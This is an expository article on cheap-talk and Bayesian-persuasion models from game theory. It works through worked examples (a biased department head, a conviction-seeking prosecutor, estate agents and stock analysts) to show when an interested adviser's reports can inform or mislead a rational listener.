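# Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion: when an adviser can be trusted to report honestly

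## The problem of advice from an interested party

Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion are two models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. In both, an adviser knows something that a listener needs for a decision, but the two want somewhat different outcomes. Crawford and Sobel modelled cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) as messages that take no money or effort to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow studied an adviser who commits to a way of reporting before learning the facts. Economists use these models, and others that fall between them, to work out how far a listener should believe lobbyists, prosecutors, stock analysts and salespeople.

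A woman selling her house hires an estate agent because he knows the local market, and when an offer comes in she asks him whether to take it or wait. Waiting means more work for him and little extra pay. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the selling agent keeps 1.5 percent of the final price. If waiting would add $11,100 to the price of a $300,000 house, he would earn about $167 more.

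In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) studied 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of real estate agents' own homes. After controlling for location, characteristics and condition, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than clients' homes, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. This is what one would expect if agents talk clients into offers that they would refuse for their own homes. The evidence is indirect, however, because sale records don't include the agents' advice, and agents may also bargain harder when the money is theirs.

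### The vocabulary

The agent is the *sender*, who has information that the decision-maker lacks. The owner is the *receiver*, who hears the *message* and chooses the action. The *state* is the fact that she needs to know and that he observes or can investigate. In this example, it is the price the house would fetch if she held out. *Bias*, written b, measures the conflict between them as the amount by which the action he wants exceeds the action she would choose if she too knew the state.

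Before the message, the receiver has a *prior*, a probability for each possible state. Afterwards she has a *posterior*, which she calculates with Bayes' rule by weighting each state's prior probability by how likely the sender was to send that message in that state. If the agent would say "take it" in any market, the message is equally likely in every state, so her posterior equals her prior.

In an *equilibrium*, the sender's reporting rule and the receiver's response to each message are best replies to each other, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's rule by Bayes' rule. This demands a lot of the receiver, who must know what the sender wants and how he behaves as a result, and interpret every message accordingly. She may still learn nothing, because when talk is free there is always an equilibrium in which she ignores every message and the sender, with no reason to inform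 her, says nothing informative.

### What "honest" can mean

Someone who asks whether an adviser is honest may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ. The first is whether his words are literally true. The second is whether they are decodable, so that a listener who knows his habits can recover the truth from them. The third is whether they are safe to take at face value, so that a trusting listener ends up with correct beliefs.

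Suppose a seller knows the quality of a used car on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and always adds 10 when he reports it. He describes a car of quality 60 as a 70. This is false, but a buyer who knows the habit subtracts 10 and learns the exact quality, while a trusting buyer believes 70 and overpays. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, classes inflated claims that buyers fully anticipate and discount as lies that do not deceive, and notes that people sometimes call them "puffery". The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* repeats a question from an executive in the book *Moral Mazes*: "if everyone knows that we're lying, is a lie really a lie?" By Sobel's definitions it is still a lie, even though it leaves the people who know about it no worse informed.

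Now take a seller who never lies. She describes the same car as "at least 60", and she always gives the highest minimum she truthfully can. Buyers who have noticed this infer exactly 60. But Sobel also defines a *credulous* receiver, who accepts the literal content of a message and infers nothing from the speaker's choice of it. A credulous buyer considers every number from 60 to 100 equally likely, so he expects 80. His estimate is off by 20 points after this true statement, compared with only 10 after the lie. Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

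Honest reports can also mislead when listeners expect exaggeration, and one adviser cannot change that expectation by deciding to be truthful. If a seller truthfully rates his product 60 in a market where everyone else adds 10, experienced buyers will conclude that it is a 50. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, uses this reasoning to explain why inflated language persists. A sender who stopped exaggerating would look worse than he is, so he keeps doing it even though lying is costly to him and fools nobody.

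When messages don't directly affect payoffs, how much they convey doesn't depend on whether they are literally true. If the sender swaps "high" and "low" throughout his rule and the receiver swaps her reading of them, she takes the same action in every state as before. Sobel uses this to show that any equilibrium of the Crawford and Sobel model in which messages affect the action has one version where the sender lies and another where he tells the truth, though never the whole truth in every state. Theorists therefore first ask what the receiver can infer from the message. They call an equilibrium *fully revealing* if she can always work out the exact state, whether or not the message is literally true.

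Deception is harder to define than lying. Many philosophers include an intention to deceive in the definition of a lie, but Sobel defines a lie only as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. He calls a message deceptive if another message available to the sender would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. By this definition, a sender can deceive a perfectly rational receiver, but not one who ignores all messages. Suppose a witness always says "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and sometimes says it when the defendant is innocent. A judge who knows this draws the right inference on average, but the witness still deceives her whenever he calls an innocent defendant guilty. Other theorists, including Kartik in joint work with Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, reserve the word for cases where the receiver's beliefs are mistaken given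 the sender's actual rule. In equilibrium, the receiver by definition has no such mistaken beliefs. Whether deception can occur in equilibrium therefore depends partly on the definition.

Share recommendations are a real case in which the same words inform one audience and mislead another. Analysts at brokerage firms have reasons to be too favourable, because a "buy" brings in more trading commissions than a "sell" and the firm may belong to a bank that is underwriting the company's shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that only 4.5 percent of recommendations were negative. They examined trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, using trade size to separate institutions from individuals. Large traders showed no unusual buying after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", which amounts to treating each recommendation as one level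 less favourable than stated. Small traders bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold". They also responded no differently to analysts with an underwriting tie than to those without one, and portfolios that followed the recommendations lost money.

The difficulty of finding out which analysts have ties partly explains why small traders did not discount the advice enough. But even an investor who could not tell the analysts apart could have discounted all of them by the average bias, and the small traders did not. The rational receiver in the models therefore describes some people in this market fairly well and others poorly.

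### Two examples and their benchmarks

Two small examples are enough to compare the models. In example A the state θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a and wants it to equal the state. The sender wants it higher by b = 0.1. Each loses the square of the miss:

receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − 0.1)²

A department head who knows what a project needs, and would like the budget a little fatter than that, is roughly in this position.

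Without advice, the receiver must choose one action for all states. Her expected loss from action a is 1/12 + (a − 1/2)², where 1/12 is the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She therefore chooses 1/2 and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Advice helps her by narrowing the range of possible states. If she learns only that the state lies in an interval of width w, she chooses the midpoint and loses w²/12 on average. Knowing which half of the scale contains the state would therefore cut her expected loss to 1/48, or about 0.021.

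If the sender could choose before learning the state, he would want the receiver to know everything. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that with squared losses the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², provided that she responds optimally to what she hears. Here b² is 0.01, so the sender's expected loss is about 0.093 under silence and 0.01 under full revelation. Once he knows the state, however, he would report a number that was 0.1 too high to a receiver who believed every number.

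Example B comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant, and her prior probability of guilt is 0.3. She gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. With no further information, the judge acquits. She is right with probability 0.7, and the prosecutor gets 0.

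The judge convicts if her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. Starting from a prior of 0.3, she needs evidence that is at least 7/3 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Evidence twice as likely under guilt raises her posterior to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so she still acquits. Evidence three times as likely raises it to 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, and she convicts. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would reach the right verdict every time, and the conviction rate would be 0.3.

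The prosecutor does not know at first who is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report all the results. If he chooses well, he can win more convictions than there are guilty defendants, even though the judge makes no error of reasoning.

The conflict of interest also differs in kind from the one in example A, where the sender and receiver disagree about the level of the action but both want it to be higher when the state is higher. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every state, so he would say "guilty" of everyone, and his word alone would be worthless.

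### What stands behind the words

If the seller who adds 10 can make any claim without penalty, and buyers subtract 10, he does better by adding 20. Buyers who catch on will subtract 20, and he will then do better by adding even more. So although buyers can decode a fixed exaggeration, it cannot be an equilibrium unless something makes a bigger one unattractive. The main models of advice differ in whether anything does this and, if so, what it is.

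Thomas Schelling noted by 1960 that talk has different effects when interests coincide and when they conflict. According to Wolitzky, thinking about the cases in between led to Crawford and Sobel's work. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey circulated another early paper on unverifiable messages in 1981. That same year, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published work on a sender who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Kartik describes unverifiable messages, where the sender can lie without penalty, and unforgeable evidence, where lying is impossible, as two extremes and places his own model between them.

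Bayesian persuasion has separate origins. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that their methods are very close to those of Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who analysed repeated games in which only one player knows which game is being played. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo in 2007, and Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal in 2010, had also studied, under more specific assumptions, senders who control what others learn.

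| Regime | Is the sender committed to a reporting rule? | Can the receiver check the claims? | Founding papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | No | No | Crawford and Sobel, 1982; Green and Stokey, circulated 1981 |
| Verifiable disclosure | No | Yes; the sender can withhold evidence but not forge it | Grossman, 1981; Milgrom, 1981 |
| Costly lying | No | Not necessarily, but false claims cost the sender something | Kartik, 2008 |
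| Bayesian persuasion | Yes, before he knows the state | She knows the rule and sees its true result | Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011 |

A cheap-talk sender must find each message worth sending once he knows the state, which rules out many reporting rules that he would have gladly adopted beforehand. Commitment lets him use those rules. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he gains at least as much from persuasion as he could in any of the other regimes, so their model gives an upper limit on what a sender can achieve by talking. The receiver can also commit, for instance by promising in advance how she will act on each report, and Wolitzky notes that this too makes more outcomes possible.

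The estate agent has made no binding commitment. When he says "take the offer", he shows no evidence, and if the house would have sold for more ten days later, the owner will probably never find out. His advice belongs in the top row of the table.

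## Cheap talk: how much can be said when nothing backs the words

The estate agent can say "take the offer" without any expense or proof, and the department head in example A can ask for a budget in the same way. Suppose the department head's project needs between $0 and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. He knows the amount and would like $100,000 more, while the finance director wants to grant exactly what the project needs. In millions of dollars, the amount needed is the state θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the extra he would like is the bias b, which is 0.1.

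If the director believed every figure, a head whose project needed 0.4 would ask for 0.5 and get exactly what he wanted. No private code would solve this problem. If the code fully revealed what the project needed, she would grant 0.5 whenever he sent the message for 0.5, and he could send that message when the project needed only 0.4.

The director's words can still be informative, even though he can add back any discount that she applies. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a message can be imprecise and still have meaning. If the director only ever draws one of a few conclusions, the exaggerations open to him may all be too large to tempt him.

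Suppose the project could need only 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A head who needs 1/4 wants 0.35. He tells the truth because that leaves him 0.1 short, while claiming 1/2 would give him 0.15 too much. On a grid like this, the head will report honestly as long as his bias is no more than half the gap between neighbouring states. Wolitzky uses the same four states with a bias of 3/16, which is too large. A sender in state 0 then misses by 3/16 if he is truthful but by only 1/16 if he claims 1/4. As the grid becomes finer, any fixed bias eventually makes full revelation impossible. When every amount is possible, the two sides can create gaps only by using vague messages.

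### Two words that the director can believe

Suppose the head uses two words, "modest" for needs below some cutoff t and "large" for needs above it. The director grants the midpoint of the indicated range, t/2 for "modest" and (1 + t)/2 for "large".

If the cutoff is 0.5, the director grants 0.25 for "modest" and 0.75 for "large". A head who needs 0.45 wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he says "large", as does every head who needs more than 0.4. Once the director realises this, she takes "modest" to mean below 0.4 and grants 0.2 or 0.7. The head then switches words at 0.35. Her next adjustment moves the switch to 0.325, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 0.3.

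The adjustment stops at 0.3. The grants are 0.15 and 0.65, and a head who needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between them. A head who needs less prefers 0.15, and one who needs more prefers 0.65. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. This is a *partition equilibrium*, in which the sender reveals only which interval contains the state.

The same reasoning works for any number of intervals. Call the cutoffs t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. At each cutoff between two intervals, the sender's preferred action must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

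tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the N widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Dean (2017) reaches the same condition in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, for a bias in the opposite direction. With b = 0.1, the left side of the condition is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so two is the maximum. Even if the lowest of three intervals shrank to nothing, the other two would need widths of 0.4 and 0.8, which would not fit on the scale.

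A sender who always wants more is most informative when he asks for little. Here, "modest" narrows the need to a range of 0.3, while "large" leaves a range of 0.7.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general preferences. Wolitzky's version of the argument starts with any two actions that the receiver sometimes takes. In some state the sender is indifferent between them, so his preferred action in that state lies between the two. He induces the lower action only below that state and the higher one only above it, so the receiver's preferred action in that state also lies between them. The sender's and receiver's preferred actions differ by the bias, so the two actions he can induce must be at least that far apart, and only a limited number fit on the scale. The theorem that partition equilibria exist is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect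 statements in its original proof and published a corrected one.

### What the conflict costs each side

The state falls in an interval of width w with probability w, and the receiver then loses w²/12 on average, so the interval adds w³/12 to her expected loss. With intervals of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031, compared with 0.083 under silence. Two vague words therefore give her about 63 percent of the benefit of full information. If the head would report honestly using a cutoff of 0.5, the receiver's expected loss would be only 0.021.

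For N intervals, adding up the cubes gives

receiver's expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is what she would lose with N equal intervals, and the rest comes from their being unequal. The sender's expected loss is higher by b², as it was in the benchmarks. For several biases, the most informative equilibrium looks like this:

| Bias b | Intervals | Cutoffs | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
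|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.1458 |

With a bias of only 0.01, the sender is already limited to seven distinguishable messages, although the receiver loses little by it. Communication stops completely at b = 1/4, where the cutoff between two intervals, 1/2 − 2b, reaches zero. At that bias, a head whose project needs nothing wants 0.25, which is equally far from the 0 he would get if the director knew the truth and the 0.5 she grants when she knows nothing. With a larger bias he prefers the 0.5, so nobody will admit to a low need, and the only equilibrium left is *babbling*, in which the receiver ignores every message.

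The two sides' interests still overlap a good deal when this happens. At b = 0.3, both want a larger grant for a project that needs more. The head's expected loss is about 0.173 under babbling. It would be 0.09 if the director always learned the truth, but the head cannot commit to telling it.

The bias also doesn't bring him any more money on average. After each message the director grants the average need for that message, so the average grant over all states equals the average need. With b = 0.1 he gets 0.15 with probability 0.3 and 0.65 with probability 0.7, which averages 0.5, though he would like 0.6. His wish for more only makes his reports vaguer, and as a result each of them loses 0.031 more than under full revelation.

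Before the head learns the state, then, he and the director both want the equilibrium with the most intervals. Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007) lists this as a general property of such games under a regularity condition that example A satisfies. Both sides' expected payoffs rise with the number of intervals and, for a given number, fall as the bias grows.

### When talk conveys everything, something or nothing

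In example B the prosecutor wants a conviction in every state. He would never make a statement that led to conviction less often than another he could make, so all the statements he uses must lead to conviction equally often. The judge convicts only if her posterior is at least 0.5, and her posteriors cannot all be that high because they must average to the prior of 0.3. She therefore cannot convict after every statement, so she acquits everyone, whatever the prosecutor says, just as she would without advice.

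Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case in which a worker, Sally, tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. The employer considers the two equally likely. It gains 1 by putting a high-ability worker in a demanding job, 3 by putting a low-ability worker in an undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If Sally also does better in the job that fits her, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer ignores her claim. It gives her the undemanding job because it expects to gain 1.5 from doing so, compared with 0.5 from giving her the demanding one. If Sally's ability is high, she then ends up in the wrong job, although both she and the employer would gain if she could convince it of her ability.

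A claim is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Sally's claim "My ability is high" is self-signalling if she wants the job that fits her ability, but not if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability.

Wolitzky gives an exact condition for full revelation when the receiver has a single best action in each state. In every state, the sender must like the receiver's best action at least as much as the actions the receiver would take in other states. Their interests need not be identical, as we saw in the grid with a bias of 0.1.

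Zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, are the opposite extreme. Every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. This result requires the gains and losses to match in size, not just that the two sides disagree about which actions are better. Talk is equally useless when the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, as the prosecutor does. With more than two actions, a sender whose preferences are the same in every state can sometimes convey some information, provided he is indifferent among all the messages he uses. A mediator or a noisy channel can also change what information reaches the receiver.

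Between these extremes, the sender agrees with the receiver in some states and disagrees in others. The estate agent can be in this position. Suppose waiting would raise the price by between $0 and $20,000, with every amount equally likely. Waiting would cost the owner $6,000 in mortgage payments and inconvenience, and the agent $150 worth of extra work. Since the agent keeps 1.5 percent of the price, he wants to wait only if the price would rise by at least $10,000. For simplicity, the owner's gain is calculated without subtracting the commission on the increase.

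If he says "wait", she knows the increase is at least $10,000, and she waits. If he says "take it", she knows the increase is below $10,000 and averages $5,000. That average is less than the cost of waiting, so she takes the offer, although waiting would be better if the increase is between $6,000 and $10,000. Without advice, she would always wait and gain $4,000 on average. With his biased advice she gains an average of $4,500, and with full information she would gain $4,900.

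But if waiting cost her only $4,000, she would still learn something about the market from his advice, but it wouldn't change her decision. Even after hearing "take it", she would expect to get another $5,000 by waiting, so she would wait whatever he said.

### Choosing among equilibria

Babbling is always an equilibrium in cheap talk, even where informative talk is possible. Example A therefore has two possible outcomes when b = 0.1, babbling and the one with two words. When b = 0.01 it has seven, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. The theory puts an upper limit on how much the sender can convey, but some further argument is needed to predict how much he will.

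Crawford and Sobel suggested concentrating on the most informative equilibrium, and most applied work has done so. One reason is that both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this compelling, because the sender speaks after he has learned the state, and in some states he would prefer a less informative equilibrium. A head who needs 0.4 wants 0.5, which he gets under babbling, but he gets 0.65 in the equilibrium with two words. Babbling is better for every head who needs between 0.225 and 0.475, which is a quarter of all possible cases.

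The usual ways of ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a receiver may believe after a message she did not expect. Kartik (2005) points out in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that any cheap-talk outcome can arise in an equilibrium where the sender uses every available message. No message is then unexpected, so these restrictions never apply.

Chen and colleagues propose a condition they call *no incentive to separate*, or NITS. It requires that a sender in the lowest state do at least as well in the equilibrium as he would if the receiver knew his state. A head whose project needs nothing wants 0.1 but would get 0 if the director knew the truth, a miss of 0.1. Under babbling he gets 0.5 and misses by 0.4, so babbling fails the condition. With two words he gets 0.15 and misses by only 0.05, so this equilibrium passes.

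They show that an equilibrium with the largest possible number of intervals always satisfies NITS. Under the same regularity condition as before, it is the only one that does. In other settings, several equilibria can satisfy NITS. If the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and the bias is below 1/4, NITS rules out babbling but allows both full revelation and an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0.

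A sender with an upward bias normally wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is. But when she groups the lowest state with much higher ones, a sender in the lowest state would rather reveal it. The basic model gives him no way to prove it, so she may not believe him.

Chen and colleagues answer by changing the game slightly. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the sender always reports the exact number honestly, and a tiny chance that the receiver believes whatever number she hears. Suppose also that strategic heads babble by all saying "1". Any lower number can then come only from an honest head, so the director believes it. A strategic head whose project needs nothing can therefore say "0.1" and get exactly what he wants, so this babbling is not an equilibrium, however rare honest heads are. The argument does not work if strategic heads scatter their reports over the whole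 scale, because no number would then identify an honest head.

The general result requires that a strategic sender never reports a lower number in a higher state. Under this restriction, any equilibrium that remains as the chance of honesty and credulity shrinks to zero satisfies NITS. A small cost of lying gives the same result if the receiver also never responds to a higher number with a lower action. In a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, Chen and colleagues note that without the restriction on the sender, every equilibrium of the original game can survive when a few honest senders and credulous receivers are added.

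Other arguments also favour the most informative equilibrium. Kartik lets the sender burn money as well as send a message, with the receiver seeing both before she acts, and then reduces the amount available towards zero. If the receiver's beliefs are also restricted and the usual regularity condition holds, only the most informative equilibrium remains. He advises caution in using this result because the restriction on beliefs is so strong. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, instead require both sides to use monotonic strategies and repeatedly delete those that do worse than others. Under a regularity condition, a single equilibrium survives. They also prove that players who keep adjusting to each other's latest behaviour converge on it, much as the head and the director moved from a cutoff of 0.5 towards 0.3.

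These results give a better reason to expect informative talk than the fact that both sides want it beforehand. But nearly all of them assume in some form that higher numbers go with higher states, which is already part of sharing a language. There is also a more practical reason to doubt babbling as a prediction. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) observe in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* that a parent who has threatened never again to believe a child who lies would rather renegotiate than carry out the threat, because ignoring the child from then on would hurt them both.

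### What the words mean

Swapping "high" and "low" leaves the receiver's actions unchanged, and the words need not relate to the subject. Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as the employer understands her. *Meaningful Talk*, a working paper published by the Inter-American Development Bank, treats this as a defect in the theory. People who hear a statement know what its words mean, but in these models the literal meaning doesn't affect how the receiver updates her beliefs.

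Farrell and Rabin think that real listeners start with the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Listeners may decide that he is lying, but they don't treat plain English as meaningless. If Sally and her employer both want her in the right job, babbling requires the employer to hear "my ability is high" and not understand it, which Farrell and Rabin regard as absurd. They think that when people share a rich language, talk can be useless because of a lack of trust but not because of a lack of comprehension.

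Farrell (1993) turned this idea into a formal test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. Suppose the sender departs from an equilibrium with a *neologism*, an unexpected statement of the form "my state is in this set". The receiver understands the statement and has to decide whether to believe it. She should believe it if being believed would make the sender better off than in the equilibrium when his state is in the set, and only then. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no neologism is credible in this sense.

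In example A, the director grants 0.5 under babbling. Suppose the head says "my project needs less than 0.2". If the director believes him, she grants 0.1 instead. A head who needs exactly 0.2 wants 0.3, which is halfway between the two grants, so he is indifferent between them. Only heads who need less than 0.2 gain from the statement. It is therefore credible, and babbling fails the test.

Unfortunately, it also rules out the equilibrium with two words. Suppose the head says "my project needs more than 0.633". If the director believes him, she grants about 0.817 instead of 0.65. A head who needs 0.633 wants 0.733, again halfway between the two grants, so exactly those with larger needs gain. This statement is therefore credible too, and no equilibrium is left. Chen and colleagues report that this always happens in the uniform case with squared losses when the game has more than one equilibrium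 outcome.

The statement would not stay credible for long. If heads with needs above 0.633 used it regularly, "large" would come to mean a need between 0.3 and 0.633, and the director would respond to it with 0.467. A head who needed 0.6 and wanted 0.7 would then prefer 0.817 to 0.467, and would falsely claim to need more than 0.633. The test compares the new statement with the old equilibrium, which would not survive if the sender could make the statement whenever he liked. It therefore shows that the two-word equilibrium is vulnerable, but not what would replace it.

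NITS avoids the problem by being less demanding. Chen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium that fails NITS also fails Farrell's test, because the sender could credibly claim to be in some range at the bottom of the scale. NITS does not reject an equilibrium merely because the sender could make a credible claim about the top. Some equilibrium therefore always passes, but senders with high states cannot use statements that the director should believe by Farrell's reasoning. Farrell's test still has some predictive value. In the laboratory games of *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018), subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

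Taking literal meaning seriously does not always favour more communication. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The employer can hire her for one of the tasks or as a highly paid manager who chooses between them. If she is hired as manager, she and the employer each get 3. If the employer knew the right task, it would hire her for that task at a lower salary, giving her 2 and itself 5. Hiring her for the wrong task would give her 1 and the employer −2.

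In one equilibrium, Sally reveals the right task before the employer hires her. This requires the employer to interpret everything she might say as pointing to one task or the other, even "I won't tell you until you hire me as manager". If the employer can understand a refusal, she will refuse. Without knowing which task is right, the employer would expect only 1.5 from guessing, so it makes her manager. The most informative equilibrium is implausible here because it depends on the employer not understanding a plain refusal. The employer would gain from the information, but Sally, unlike the department head, does better by keeping it to herself.

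## Bayesian persuasion: advice from a sender bound to a reporting rule

The department head in example A would gain if the finance director always learned what the project needed, but once the head knows the figure, he is tempted to inflate it. Before anyone has costed the project, he could hire an outside surveyor and tell her to send her estimate straight to the director, leaving himself no chance to change it.

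Bayesian persuasion is the theory of advice under this kind of *commitment*. The sender chooses a *signalling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of events, which runs as follows:

1. The sender chooses a signalling scheme.
2. The receiver sees which scheme he has chosen.
3. Chance determines the state.
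4. Chance draws a message, using the probabilities that the scheme gives for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message, updates her prior and acts.

Once the message has been drawn at random, the sender can neither change nor withhold it. He need not know the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient but can choose how precise a test to order. The model also covers some senders who do know the state, such as Kamenica's example of a school that knows each student's ability. If the school publishes a grading policy and keeps to it, employers can work out what a B indicates about a student's ability.

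In cheap talk, the receiver has to work out from the sender's interests how he would behave. Her task is easier here because she knows the reporting rule, which fixes what each message means. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that babbling equilibria therefore disappear.

### The prosecutor's best investigation

In example B the judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and she convicts if her posterior is at least 0.5. Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that ends in a report of "guilty" or "innocent". He has no reason to let a guilty defendant go free, so he makes sure that it always reports "guilty" for the guilty. Let x be the probability that it also reports "guilty" for an innocent defendant. After hearing "guilty", the judge's posterior is

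0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5 as long as x is at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, so he sets x to 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because the judge convicts a group only if at least half of its members are guilty, and there are only 30 guilty defendants.

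The report gives the judge information but has no value to her. "Innocent" proves innocence, and "guilty" raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. Of every 100 defendants, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, so she is right 70 percent of the time, just as she would be if she acquitted everyone without an investigation. The investigation leads her to convict 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. Both mistakes lower her payoff equally, though most people would not consider them equally bad.

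The judge gains nothing because a report of "guilty" leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she strictly preferred to convict, the prosecutor could have reported a few more innocent defendants as guilty and she would still have convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features of this solution hold quite widely. When the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. When she has a finite number of actions and remains unsure of the state, she is indifferent between two of them, apart from some special cases.

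A stricter judge gets better information. Suppose she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts only if her posterior is at least 0.9. The prosecutor must then cut x to 1/21, which lowers the conviction rate to one third. His report now nearly reveals the truth, but given how she weighs the two errors, she is still no better off than if she acquitted everyone. In cheap talk, closer interests generally produced more information. Here, a judge whose standard suits the prosecutor better gets less information, because he needs less evidence to persuade her.

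The prosecutor succeeds because of the 40 cases in which the investigation reports "innocent". He would rather change the report in each of these cases, but if he could, the judge would ignore him, as she does in cheap talk.

The prosecutor also has less influence if the judge has information of her own, as Bergemann and Morris show in a more general setting. Suppose that before the prosecutor starts, an alibi check clears 50 of every 100 defendants, all of them innocent. Each of the other 50 is guilty with probability 0.6, so the judge convicts them all unless she learns more. The prosecutor therefore does best by not investigating. The conviction rate is now 50 percent instead of 60, and the judge is right in 80 cases out of 100.

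### What a scheme can do to beliefs

The judge's posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior of 0.3. The average posterior equals the prior under every scheme, a property Kamenica and Gentzkow call *Bayes plausibility*. If the judge expected an investigation to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident before it begins.

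Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that the sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. The probability of sending a message in a given state is the state's posterior probability after that message, times the overall probability of the message, divided by the state's prior probability. When the defendant is innocent, the sender therefore reports "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or 3/7.

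A second simplification is to treat every message as a recommended action. If two messages both lead the judge to convict, the sender can merge them into one, and she will still want to convict after hearing it. He therefore never needs more messages than she has actions. His recommendations must satisfy *obedience constraints*, which require that the receiver want to follow each one, given what it reveals about the state. Let g be the probability that the scheme recommends conviction for a guilty defendant, and x the probability that it does so for an innocent one. The constraints are

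0.3g ≥ 0.7x (she obeys "convict")

0.7(1 − x) ≥ 0.3(1 − g) (she obeys "acquit")

The prosecutor maximises 0.3g + 0.7x. The objective and constraints are linear in g and x, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The answer is again g = 1 and x = 3/7.

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's posterior gives the same solution. The payoff is 0 until the posterior reaches 0.5, and 1 from there on. A scheme with two messages corresponds to two points on the graph, and the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. At the prior of 0.3, the line from a posterior of 0 to a posterior of 0.5 has a height of 0.6, and no other line is higher. The *concave closure* of the graph gives the greatest height that such lines can reach at each prior. Here it rises from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5 and is flat afterwards.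 Finding it is called *concavification*.

Kamenica traces the method to Cold War research. Between 1966 and 1968, the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employed game theorists including Aumann and Maschler. One of their concerns was that the American strategy in a series of arms control conferences might reveal something about the American arsenal to the Soviets.

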